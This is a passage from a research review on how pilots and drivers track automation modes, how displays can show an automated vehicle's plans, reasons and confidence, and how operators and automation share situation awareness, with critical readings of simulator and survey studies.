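Pilots often looked at a wrong mode without reporting it. Three times in each flight, the experimenters displayed a mode that was wrong for that stage and left it there for several minutes. The eye tracker recorded 31 cases in which a pilot looked at the wrong mode, and the pilot called out the error in only one of them.

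The experimenters also left the pilots cruising in a mode that would not start the descent when it was due. Four of the 20 made sure they were in the right mode in time. Nine others looked at the label for the wrong mode during the cruise but did nothing. The remaining seven either never looked or had gaps in their eye data. The nine who looked either did not take the label in or did not know what the mode would do. Making the label more visible would help only in the first case.

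Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) studied six whole crews, who each flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice so that each pilot had a turn at the controls. The pilots were supposed to check each mode change on the annunciator and say it aloud. They called out 146 of the 521 changes in the 12 flights, and only 32 of those callouts came after a look at the annunciator. In the other 114, the pilot named the new mode without checking it, presumably because it was the one they expected. A callout made without checking can't reveal that the automation has entered an unexpected mode. For 40% of the 418 changes that the eye tracker captured, neither pilot looked at the annunciator within 20 seconds.

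These samples are small, and a pilot who doesn't look at the annunciator may still know the mode, for example after pressing a button and feeling the aircraft respond. The annunciator is also small, and Mumaw and colleagues wonder whether eye trackers are precise enough to assign a glance to one part of the screen. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, discusses what such data can reveal about awareness. A 2004 Boeing paper, quoted by Rosenkrans, said that 30 to 40% of changes "go undetected". That is an overstatement if the figure comes from the same measurements, as seems likely.

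The 31 glances that led to one callout suggest that counting glances can also overstate awareness, because a pilot can look at a label and still be unaware of the problem. Flight paths are better evidence here. In a simulator experiment reported in 1995, researchers triggered uncommanded changes in the climb and descent modes, which the annunciator showed normally. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path.

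Pilots look at the annunciator more at some times than at others. In the studies that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, pilots spent 2 to 5% of their viewing time on it during approaches flown by the autopilot, compared with 11 to 31% on the artificial horizon. The annunciator's share rose to 16% when crews had to abandon a landing and climb away, in the one study that measured it. Pilots may be checking the annunciator when they expect it to change, which is a poor way to catch changes that nobody ordered.

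### Place and colour

Car designers have more freedom than aircraft designers over where to put a mode display, and some have tried moving it off the screen entirely. In a simulator experiment, 32 people drove a car that switched between manual driving and Level 2 and Level 3 automation. An icon on the centre console always showed the mode, and a sound marked each change. In two of their three drives, they also had coloured lights on the steering wheel, below the windscreen and in the footwell.

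When the researchers asked afterwards what they had noticed, 26 people mentioned the icon, 23 the lights on the wheel and 21 the lights below the windscreen. Only four mentioned the footwell, even though the pedals are there. The lights on the wheel were the easiest to see but also the most likely to annoy. The researchers therefore recommended using the windscreen to show the mode permanently and the wheel for brief signals, such as when a mode becomes available.

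The lights' effect on mode awareness is less clear. Each drive included a text message that arrived during Level 2, when the driver should have ignored it. Drivers answered it ten times with the icon alone, seven times with lights that blinked at each change, and five times with steady lights. These numbers are too small to show whether the designs differed, and the lights made no significant difference to workload or trust. Most of the drivers who replied said they knew they were not supposed to. They had read the display correctly but decided the message was easy enough to answer anyway.

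The researchers chose the colours with a survey of 68 people, who associated cyan most strongly with automation and blue next. Cyan therefore meant Level 3 and blue meant Level 2. Seven of the 32 drivers found the two hard to tell apart, which matters because drivers must watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level 3. Colour works better for a simple contrast, such as green and white on the annunciator, and with a label beside it for anyone who confuses the colours.

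### Sound and touch

A sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere. In a road study in California in 2019, many drivers overlooked the icon for keeping their hands on the wheel until the car chimed. The chime was useful because it came with an icon that showed what it meant. A tone alone, like the chirp on the Royal Majesty, signals only that something has happened, and then it stops. In the simulator with the lights, only ten of the 32 drivers mentioned the sounds when asked what they had noticed, although some of the others may have heard them without thinking of them as indicators.

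Touch can help operators tell controls apart, to a modest extent. Pilots have turned the speed knob instead of the heading knob because the two did not differ in shape and position, and the FAA now asks manufacturers to design controls to avoid this error. Researchers have also built steering wheels and seats that vibrate.

A steering wheel's resistance can also convey the mode, although drivers do not always interpret it as intended. In the California study, the wheel locked when the highest mode was active, to show that the car had taken over. In Level 2, where the car only assisted, the designers meant the steering force as help, but some drivers felt that the car was competing with them for control and concluded that they could let go.

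### The Delft study of Level 2 displays

Many cars display the requirement to keep hands on the wheel only in a pop-up warning, after the driver has let go. The rest of the time, the driver usually sees a steering wheel symbol for lane keeping, which some manufacturers draw with hands on it and others without. A driver could reasonably take the version without hands as permission to let go.

Soyeon Kim, who also led the Gothenburg road study, tested alternative displays with colleagues at Delft in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control* (Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025). They collected 23 Level 2 displays from 20 car brands and reduced them to their common elements. Speed control was drawn in three ways (the gap to the car ahead as blocks, as a carpet, or not at all), and steering control in five, with various combinations of lanes and a steering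 wheel. The hands-on duty was shown by an icon with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", by the icon alone, or not at all. Combining these options gave 45 displays. The analysis covered 1,080 people with experience of Level 2, who each saw one still picture and answered questions about what the driver and the car were each doing.

The speed and steering graphics made no measurable difference to who people thought was in control. Whichever graphic they saw, over 30% of people said the car had full control of speed, and over 8% said the driver did. For steering, about 16% said the car had full control and over 18% said the driver did. The rest thought the car and driver shared control in some way.

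The hands-on message did help. With no message, 82.5% knew they had to keep their hands on the wheel. The icon raised this to about 88%, and the icon with text to about 94%. The text also led more people to say the driver was fully in control of the steering. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the driver's duty in words as well as a picture.

The questionnaire's introduction had already told everyone that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. This makes the 82.5% look worse, because about one person in six got the answer wrong or was unsure minutes after reading it. The gain from the text might be larger or smaller among people who had not just read the answer.

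The lack of any effect from the other graphics is only limited evidence against them, because every picture also contained the same two standard symbols for cruise control and lane keeping, so nobody had to rely on the graphics alone. Some of the disagreement probably came from the question, since "partly" and "jointly" are both defensible answers when a car nudges the wheel and the driver also steers. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to the way these cars divide the work, which better graphics cannot fix.

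People looking at a still picture also give it their full attention. The drivers in California who overlooked the hands-on icon had a similar message in front of them but were busy driving. It is safer to treat the 94% as a measure of how well people understand the message once they have looked at it.

A permanent text message takes up space, needs translating and adds to what a driver might read instead of watching the road. It may also conflict with other items on the display. Trust in the car dropped when the hands-on message appeared with one steering graphic that also showed a steering wheel, perhaps because the two similar pictures meant different things. This was one combination out of 45, so the drop may be due to chance.

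### Telling drivers what their role is

A display can name the active mode or tell the driver what to do in it. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) compared the two approaches at BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, using videos of displays for seven systems, from adaptive cruise control to remote driving. One version used marketing-style names, such as "Premium Cruise" for Level 2 and "Ultimate Pilot" for Level 3. The other called these "Assisted Mode" and "Automated Mode", and showed a reminder just after activation for five of the seven systems. The Level 2 reminder asked the driver to supervise and correct. The Level 3 reminder said that the driver could disengage but had to remain available to take over.

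The 37 participants were institute employees from outside the automotive department. Each watched one version and answered questions after every video:

| | Descriptive names and reminders (19 people) | Marketing-style names (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about their role | 73% | 50% |
| Correct about who does the driving | 68% | 53% |
| Correct about how they may behave | 68% | 51% |
| Correct about permitted activities, such as a nap | 53% | 44% |
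| Put all the names in order of automation | 6 people | nobody |
| Put all the icons in order of automation | 15 people | 8 people |

All the differences except the one for permitted activities were statistically significant. The icons were identical in both versions, so the people who did better with them probably understood the systems better. The two groups were about equally sure of their answers, which suggests that a driver with a badly named system may not feel confused.

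The experiment's design somewhat favours the descriptive version. Before the videos, all participants read an explanation from BASt that divides automation into assisted, automated and autonomous driving and gives the human's role in each. The descriptive names reuse those words, so participants could match the names to the explanation. The descriptive names were also in German, the participants' own language, while the marketing-style names were in English. Names and reminders always came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, although more than half of the descriptive group said they had relied on the reminders.

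The advantage was particularly large for the version of Level 2 that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they keep watching the road. Czupi and Shi suggest that people find this combination counterintuitive because a car that does not need their hands seems to be doing all the driving. If so, drivers are reasoning from what the car does, and its label has to overcome that impression.

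### When the car's behaviour contradicts the label

In the California study, *Who's in charge?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020) examined this kind of reasoning by having 20 people drive a Volvo for about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. The car had a Level 2 mode and a simulated Level 4 mode, in which a hidden driver in the back controlled the car. Before the drive, the researchers explained in speech and in writing what each mode could do and who was responsible in it. The drivers should have felt responsible in Level 2 but not in Level 4, yet afterwards only two of the 20 did.

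In interviews, drivers said they had worked out their role from who was steering and braking, how well the car was doing it, whether they could switch the automation off, and the fact that they were sitting in the driver's seat. Only two mentioned the hands-on icon as a reason for feeling responsible in Level 2. Some said the steering was so good that they saw no need to step in.

Smooth driving could undermine a label that tells drivers to supervise a Level 2 system. Each uneventful minute gives them a little more evidence that they don't need to watch. The label is right, because the car will occasionally fail, but a driver may go months without seeing a failure. Frequent failures would teach drivers to supervise the system, but no manufacturer would want to sell one that unreliable.

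The study gives only limited support to this account, however. Most of its drivers felt responsible in both modes, so the more common mistake was to keep feeling responsible in Level 4, which wastes the automation but isn't dangerous. Novakazi and colleagues found that only one driver gave the system's good performance as a reason for feeling less responsible in Level 2. Ninety minutes is also too short for trust to build up as it might over months of commuting. The study provides stronger evidence that an explanation before the drive and an icon during it were not enough to make clear to drivers who was in charge.

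One way to show which mode is active is to make the modes feel different to drive. Kim and colleagues point out that most lane-keeping systems assist only when needed, so the driver has to keep steering, whereas others, such as Tesla's Autopilot, do not require this. Having to steer constantly reminds the driver of the mode, but it reduces some of the comfort the system was meant to provide.

### More signals or fewer modes

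Adding another signal does not necessarily help when people miss the first. In the Amsterdam to London flights, the modes changed about 43 times per flight, so a sound for every change would go off every minute or two, nearly always for something harmless. Crews would probably learn to ignore it, as the Royal Majesty's officers seem to have done with the letters on their GPS screen. Blinking lights did not help the drivers in the simulator. The drivers ranked them last, below having no lights at all, and only ten of the 32 noticed any difference from the steady ones.

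A more explicit display can also fail to reduce mode confusion. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) tested two displays on the 16 drivers in Gothenburg. They counted 15 cases of mode confusion with the more explicit display and ten with the simpler one. With so few drivers, this does not prove that the extra detail did harm, but it gives little support for adding more.

It makes more sense to reserve sounds and flashes for mode changes that alter the operator's duty or that the operator did not command. The designer can identify these from the list of modes. The rest can appear on a permanent display without either signal.

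The alternative is to reduce the number of modes. A typical airliner has about 25 for thrust, turning and climbing. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing researchers have presented a design, made from scratch, that needs seven. Its labels describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", so pilots would not have to memorise the rules behind each mode. Approach, landing and even taxiing use the same modes as the rest of the flight. If the nine pilots who saw the wrong label did nothing because they did not know what it meant, this design addresses the cause. But Rosenkrans gives no results from trials with pilots, so the benefit is still unproven. New interfaces also take a long time to reach the fleet, so Mumaw wanted better training in the meantime.

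Reducing the number of modes has to reduce how much the pilot needs to know. Giving different behaviours one name only shortens the list of labels. On existing aircraft, several modes share the name "vertical navigation", and Boeing found that some pilots wrongly believed they all take their target altitudes from the flight plan.

BASt's explanation sorts the five levels of car automation into three human roles: driver (Levels 1 and 2), user (Level 3) and passenger (Levels 4 and 5). This is close to Degani and Heymann's grouping of machine states. Sorting by role is a sensible way to decide which levels can share a name. Levels 4 and 5 can share one because the person has nothing to do in either, but the two versions of Level 2 need labels that differ at least in part, since only one requires hands on the wheel.

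A manufacturer could also leave out a mode, which should reduce confusion if the findings of the experiment by Feldhütter and others apply more generally. But in a Level 3 car without Level 2, the driver would have to do all the steering wherever Level 3 is unavailable.

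## Showing what the automation will do next and why

A driver who reads the mode label correctly may still not know what the car will do next. A car in Level 2 may hold its speed, brake or, on some models, change lanes, all under the same label. On the Boeing 737, the vertical navigation mode covers an even wider range of behavior. For the crew who missed the start of their descent, the same mode held the aircraft level and then put it into a dive.

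Operators can prevent an unwanted action only if they foresee it. A driver who learns of a lane change only when the wheel turns can correct it, but the car is already moving across by then. The mode label does not help in a silent failure, because a Level 2 car that fails to detect a pedestrian stays in Level 2 and the display correctly shows Level 2. Under the FAA standard, users should get more than a mode display. They should be able to visualise the consequences of a decision, whether they or the automation made it, and get feedback on the purpose of the automation's actions.

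### Four things to show

Suppose a Level 2 car that can change lanes by itself comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway. It is going to overtake, but a van is passing in the next lane. A display could give the driver four kinds of information:

| Information | What the driver sees | What the driver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | A green line on the road, bending into the next lane | Whether the lane is clear, and whether to allow the change |
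| Trigger | An outline around the van, and "After this van" | When the change will happen |
| Reason | "Slow lorry ahead" | Whether the reason is true and still applies |
| Confidence | "Poor view behind: check mirror" | Where the automation is most likely to be wrong |

If the trigger isn't shown, a driver who sees the line but feels no movement can't tell whether the car is waiting or has cancelled the plan. Showing the trigger matters most when something is blocking it. A message such as "Will not descend: no lower altitude selected" would have helped the 737 pilots who programmed a descent but forgot to dial in a lower altitude.

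What the driver should do about a plan depends on the reason for it. A driver who is happy to stay behind the lorry loses nothing by cancelling the overtaking, but one who cancels a lane change that leads to the exit will miss it. The objects the car has detected are also part of the reason, because the plan depends on them. If a motorcycle beside the van has no outline, the plan probably doesn't account for it.

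Confidence is the hardest of the four to show usefully. "Poor view behind" directs the driver to a mirror, whereas "80% confident" gives the driver nothing to look at. (Asking the driver to approve the change first is a further step, and depends on how much the automation may do unattended.)

An early experiment on cars, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015), compared messages about what the car was doing with messages about why. It used a driving simulator that braked automatically and played a spoken message just beforehand. Drivers who heard only the action ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better, and drivers preferred this kind of message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. One likely explanation for why the reason helped more than the action is that drivers can feel the braking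 themselves, while a message about an obstacle makes them look at the road.

### The agent transparency model

Researchers call this kind of openness *transparency*. The best-known scheme for it is the *situation-awareness-based agent transparency* model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. An agent here is any automation that makes plans or recommendations. The model has three levels, which build on one another and have nothing to do with the levels of driving automation:

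- **Level 1:** the agent's goals and what it intends to do.
- **Level 2:** the reasoning behind that.
- **Level 3:** what the agent projects will happen if the plan goes ahead.

The levels roughly follow Endsley's levels of perception, understanding and projection, but apply them to the agent instead of the outside world. In the motorway example, the green line belongs to Level 1 and "Slow lorry ahead" to Level 2. A Level 3 display would add a forecast, such as the gap to the traffic behind once the car has moved over.

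The model has no separate level for the trigger, so a designer who relies only on the model could easily leave it out. Confidence overlaps with Level 3, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) argues for treating it separately, because an operator cannot tell from a probability how the automation reached its answer.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, review the model's use with a robotic squad member, a go-between for one person and several robots, and an aid that recommends plans. They conclude that the model helps people understand the agent and trust it to the right degree, and they extend it to cover information passing from the person to the agent. But a military experiment that compared displays built on the levels found no significant difference in situation awareness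 when participants were questioned. Trust rose in only one group, whose display did not include all three levels.

The model is still a convenient checklist, but it does not establish that an operator with more levels will perform better.

### Six hazards the car did not detect

A display of the automation's plan should be most valuable when the automation fails without warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Awareness to Intent* with 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator. Each driver supervised a Level 2 car on a loop through a town. The car failed to respond to six hazards and never issued a takeover request. Three of the hazards were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

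The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of 12, half driving by day and half at night. The first group had no extra display. The second saw coloured boxes and labels around the objects the car had detected. The third saw a green line marking the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping. The fourth saw both displays. During a failure, the hazard had no box, or the planned path ran into it, or both.

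Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events in the paper's summary, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. (Six events for each of the 48 drivers would make 288.) Compared with no display, the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.6 points, and the average rating was 5.2. The planned path did not raise awareness significantly in this comparison, but it raised trust in the car by 16 points. The path and boxes together raised trust by 21 points. The average trust rating was 46.

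Wang and colleagues then built a statistical model of how the displays might affect takeovers. It multiplies a display's effect on awareness by the effect of awareness on success, and separately estimates any effect that does not pass through awareness. The last column here adds the two:

| Display | Effect through awareness | Other effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | about 0 |
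| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter. Only the three effects through awareness are statistically significant, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help mainly by improving awareness. The sums are less encouraging, particularly for the planned path, where the gain disappears. With so few drivers, though, each estimate in the third column could be off by 0.6 or 0.7 in either direction.

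It is also unclear whether greater awareness helped drivers take over in time, because they rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had succeeded. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well feel more aware than someone who has not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect the ratings. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance, which makes the link plausible but doesn't establish its direction.

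The surroundings made a clearer difference than the displays. Drivers had about a second more to spare when the hazard was in plain view, and about 0.6 seconds less at night. (The paper's discussion describes higher awareness at night, but its results show the opposite.)

Every driver had also practised one silent failure beforehand and then encountered six more in a single drive. They therefore had much more reason to look for missing boxes than a commuter has to check a green line that has been correct for months.

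### Clutter

The drivers who saw both displays rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combination overloaded them. This is a serious objection to showing all four kinds of information at once, since the motorway display would contain even more than the displays in their study did.

A designer can reduce the load on the operator by always showing the planned path and adding the trigger and reason only when the plan changes. The FAA standard also recommends pictures instead of text when workload is high, which favours drawing the path as a line on the road over describing it in words.

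Operators can learn some of the reasons in training instead of from the screen. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships. Telling them beforehand which features of the situation the aid used made them follow its advice more and perform better. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that letting operators choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

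### The planned path on the windscreen

Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, studied only the path. *Walking the Line*, an outline of an experiment from Jung's laboratory, explains the idea. People in a simulator supervise an automated car, with or without its planned route projected onto the view ahead. The car then reaches its limits without issuing a takeover request, and the researchers compare how well the two groups take over. According to Wang and colleagues, the projected path improved drivers' responses to these silent failures, a better result than Wang and colleagues got when they tested a projected path themselves.

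An online experiment with 394 drivers in Australia used photographs of traffic with the planned path drawn on them. The path was safe in some photographs and led to a dangerous manoeuvre in others. Participants correctly judged whether a human should intervene 87% of the time. This is encouraging, but every photograph included the path, so the experiment did not measure how much the path helped. Participants also had no other task besides studying the picture and answering the question.

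Adding boxes around the detected road users made no significant difference in the experiment with photographs. Drivers in Wang's simulator also gained nothing measurable from having boxes as well as the path. It is unclear from these experiments which of the two a display should show if it has room for only one. Boxes improved awareness more than the path did in the simulator, perhaps because a driver can notice a missing box as soon as the object comes into view. The path line extends only three to five seconds ahead, so it doesn't reach a hazard until the car is nearly there.

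### When the displayed plan is wrong

Showing a plan clearly may lead people to trust it even when the plan is bad, as happened with the Royal Majesty's map. Lee and Seppelt describe another case, in which a flight-planning aid's plans assumed the weather forecast was correct and led pilots to make very poor decisions. Trust can even depend on colours and layout, which have nothing to do with how well the automation works. In Wang's simulator, showing the planned path raised drivers' trust ratings, even though they gave those ratings just after the car had failed.

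Showing a faulty plan can still help, because a driver who sees that the path leads into a pedestrian has a chance to act. Designers should show the plan against something the automation did not calculate, such as the view outside or a position from a separate receiver, so that the operator can check it. A path shown on the windscreen lies over the real road, where a mistake can be obvious. The Royal Majesty's map allowed no such check, because it used the same position estimate as the autopilot.

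Displaying the plan protects only against failures that appear in it. Wang and colleagues drew the boxes and paths themselves and made each failure visible in them. They did not test a car that plans a safe path and then fails to follow it. In that case, the display would be reassuring until the car left the path.

### Reasons and confidence when the automation gives advice

Most evidence on showing reasons and confidence comes from automation that recommends a plan and leaves the decision to a person. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions, choosing between two crewless vehicles in each. They based the choice on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect each vehicle. Weather and other conditions altered these figures. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

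In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, the conditions the aid had taken into account, and the scores it projected. For example, if the aid had not taken rain into account, its graph had no rain symbol.

With the fuller display, participants accepted good advice more often, decided faster, trusted the aid more and reported slightly lower workload. They were no better at rejecting bad advice, even though the display contained the evidence they needed. The standard measure of how well people tell good advice from bad combines both kinds of decision, and it improved because participants accepted more good advice. They may have struggled to reject bad advice partly because they had to notice a missing symbol, much as drivers have to notice a missing box.

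The faster decisions partly counter the objection that explanations slow people down. But these participants had up to 25 seconds and no other task, so the result may not apply to a driver who has three seconds. Announcing a manoeuvre can also delay it, because a car that gives four seconds' notice of a lane change needs a gap that will still be there four seconds later.

The experimenters also told 67 of the participants how confident the aid was in each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that it was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Having this information made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but participants did use it. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both the bad and the good advice, and took longer.

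Confidence information had worked better in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence in each case were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But when the aid had low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so pilots were usually right to reject its advice. At 60%, advice is still more often right than wrong, and rejecting it more often in general gains nothing. Before displaying confidence, a designer should check that a low value would justify a different action and that the operator can find out which action is right.

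### What happens on average

Reviews of transparency research reach different conclusions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarizes earlier reviews as showing that people can use automation more accurately without taking longer or feeling a greater workload. Those earlier reviews include *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), which covers 81 studies. A systematic review of 17 experiments also found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, with no added workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, but the results varied with the task and the type of agent. Trust has risen in some experiments with crewless vehicles and not in others.

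Rajabiyazdi (2023) is much more sceptical in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She found 46 eligible experiments, and one of her slides is headed "Transparency is a mess" because researchers use the word for so many different displays. To make the experiments easier to compare, she grouped them by how many types of information the display added. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she pooled ten comparable studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. She had not yet pooled the results for trust, workload or situation awareness, or checked whether researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

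In her own experiment, she gave 24 chemical engineering students an aid that predicted when hydraulic parts would need replacing. The explanations for its predictions were a graph of the most important measurements, a set of decision rules, or both. She found no evidence that explanations improved performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the aid.

Trained operators might benefit more from explanations than students do. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes studies of experts in realistic tasks as generally favourable to transparency. These include Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear control-room research and *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), in which 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from a collision and grounding avoidance system.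 But Rajabiyazdi cites work by Skraaning and Jamieson as a case where performance got worse with more disclosure as the automation became more capable. Both descriptions may refer to *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), since it reports several experiments. It tested transparency in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator.

An average across such different displays is little help to a designer. A graph of which measurements influenced a prediction and a line showing the planned path running through a pedestrian both count as transparency, but the operator can check only the line at a glance.

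### Advance notice and comfort

Passengers get carsick more easily than drivers, and a common explanation is that drivers know which movement is coming. Automation makes the driver more like a passenger, so announcing each manoeuvre might help. *Knowing what's coming* (Kuiper et al., 2020) tested this with 20 people on a sled that moved back and forth along rails at irregular intervals. Each person took two 15-minute rides with the same kind of movement. They felt less ill when sounds indicated the timing and direction of the next movement than when the sounds carried no information.

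The sled only moved forwards and backwards, whereas a real journey also has bends and bumps. A sound before every movement could become irritating in city traffic, where a car brakes and turns constantly. A line on the windscreen would be quieter, but it cannot warn somebody who is reading, and being able to read is one of the main attractions of a self-driving car.

The effect of advance notice on unease is less certain. In a virtual reality study, 20 people experienced critical situations, such as a pedestrian crossing unexpectedly. They rated four ways of displaying information about the car as reasonable and necessary, and trusted the car more with them. In Wang's simulator study, however, none of the displays significantly changed how safe drivers felt, although showing the planned path raised their trust. Koo's drivers drove most safely when they heard both the car's action and the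 reason for it, but they also had more negative feelings. A manufacturer that judges messages by how pleasant drivers find them could therefore remove the ones that make them drive more safely.

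## Sharing situation awareness between operator and automation

Shared situation awareness requires information to flow both ways between the operator and the automation. A plan display carries information only from the automation to the operator, but the automation also depends on facts that only the operator can supply, such as where the trip is going and whether anybody is watching the road.

### Which facts have to match

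The operator and the automation need to share only the facts that both their tasks depend on. For example, a driver can ignore the current in the steering motor, and the car's software can ignore the reason for the trip. If only the operator or only the automation has a fact that both need, the designer must provide a way to pass it to the other.

The Level 2 car that wants to overtake a lorry while a van passes in the next lane is a convenient example:

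| Fact | Why the driver needs it | Why the car needs it | How it gets across |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van is passing | To judge whether the lane is clear | To time the lane change | Both detect it, and the display outlines the van so that the driver can compare |
| The car is about to overtake | To allow it or stop it | To carry it out | Car to driver, as a line on the display |
| The driver wants the next exit | To choose a lane | To avoid overtaking just before the exit | Driver to car, by setting the route or cancelling the change |
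| A police officer is waving traffic over | To obey | To abandon the plan | Driver to car, by taking over |
| The driver is looking away | To look back at the road | To warn the driver or delay the change | Driver to car through a camera, then car to driver as an alert |
| Dirt covers the rear sensor | To check the mirror | To cancel the change | Car to driver, if the car can detect the dirt |
| A motorcycle is behind the van, out of sight | To wait | To wait | Neither has this fact |

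Some of these facts are available to both sides, some to only one and the last to neither. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend that displays make these distinctions clear, so that people learn what the automation cannot take into account. No display can help when neither side has a fact, so the plan has to be more cautious. Here the car should leave enough room behind the van for something it can't see.

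The operator and the automation can also have the same wrong information, as on the Royal Majesty. For each fact in the table, a designer should therefore ask how the operator or the automation could check it against actual conditions.

### Automation as a team member

These ideas come from research on how people work together. Herbert Clark, a psychologist who studied language, argued in *Common ground* that everything people do jointly depends on the information they think they share. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended his work to teams in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. They argued that people can coordinate only if they can predict one another, and that predicting one another requires common ground, meaning shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that bear on the task.

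*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* also describes a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to make coordination work. Under it, each participant accepts some alignment of goals and helps build and repair common ground.

An agreement to work together depends on signals between the partners. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that partners use subtle cues to show whether they are still taking part. They may also acknowledge a message, repeat back what they understood, and show that they are getting ready to act on it. A pilot who reads a new altitude back to the controller is both acknowledging the message and showing how they understood it. The flight mode annunciator does something similar when it responds to a pilot's button press.

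On this account, a designer needs to give the automation three properties. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two of them. *Observability* means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. *Directability* means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to. The third, *predictability*, comes from the work on common ground. A line on the road that bends into the next lane makes the overtaking car observable and predictable, and a button that cancels the lane change makes it directable.

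*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, puts interdependence at the centre of design, so the designer has to work out what each party needs from the other. The lane-change table is a small example of this.

### The fourteen heuristics

In December 2025, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo turned this research into 14 rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, for people who design or assess displays. They group them by what a team has to do:

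| The team has to | The design should provide |
|---|---|
| Detect events | Signals that stand out and differ from one another; data arranged so that patterns are visible |
| Make sense of them | Displays that match the complexity of the situation; current data beside past and expected values |
| Adapt | No more interruption than necessary; full control for the person; the freedom to do more or less of the work |
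| Shift perspective | Overview and detail together; easy movement between views |
| Coordinate | How the automation works in general; why it made this decision; its mode and what will change it; what it will do next; signs that it has misread the world |

Several of these restate familiar advice about modes and plans, but the last also requires the display to reveal a mismatch between the automation and the actual situation, even when the automation has not detected it. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of mud on a self-driving car's sensors, which might make a clear road look full of obstacles. A warning light would not help, because the same bad data would control it. They suggest showing the automation's data and priorities beside other information about the world, so that a person can spot the conflict.

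The heuristics came from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners tried an early version on five designs. After a revision, 13 others each used the heuristics to rate two technologies, on a scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied", and commented on the wording. This process should have made the heuristics easier to use, but it did not test whether designs that follow them work better, which Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge still needs testing. For now, the heuristics are best used as a checklist for finding problems, and a high score is not evidence of safety.

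They also deal almost entirely with what the person can see and do. None of the 14 explains how the automation should detect whether the person is paying attention.

### Whether a machine has anything to share

One objection to calling automation a team member is that common ground, as Clark uses the term, consists of what people think they share, and a car doesn't think anything about its driver and can't enter into an agreement. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two tennis players, who must assume that they share the rules, a perception of their surroundings and a commitment to the current game. It notes that common ground raises important issues for artificial agents.

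As a design goal, shared situation awareness requires only that the values stored in the machine match the operator's beliefs, and that both change when the facts change. Similarly, a tennis player can practise with a ball machine that has no commitment to the game, as long as the player knows when the next ball is coming and the machine's settings match the shots the player wants. An assessor can check for shared awareness by comparing the machine's data with the operator's answers, without deciding whether the machine understands anything.

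The objection still matters when something goes wrong. A human opponent would stop serving if the player fell over, but the ball machine will keep firing unless it has a sensor to detect a fall. Automation can repair a misunderstanding only in ways its designers foresaw, so the operator has to do most of the repair. Calling the automation a team member could hide this and lead operators to expect a warning that it was not designed to give.

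### How a car judges whether the driver is watching

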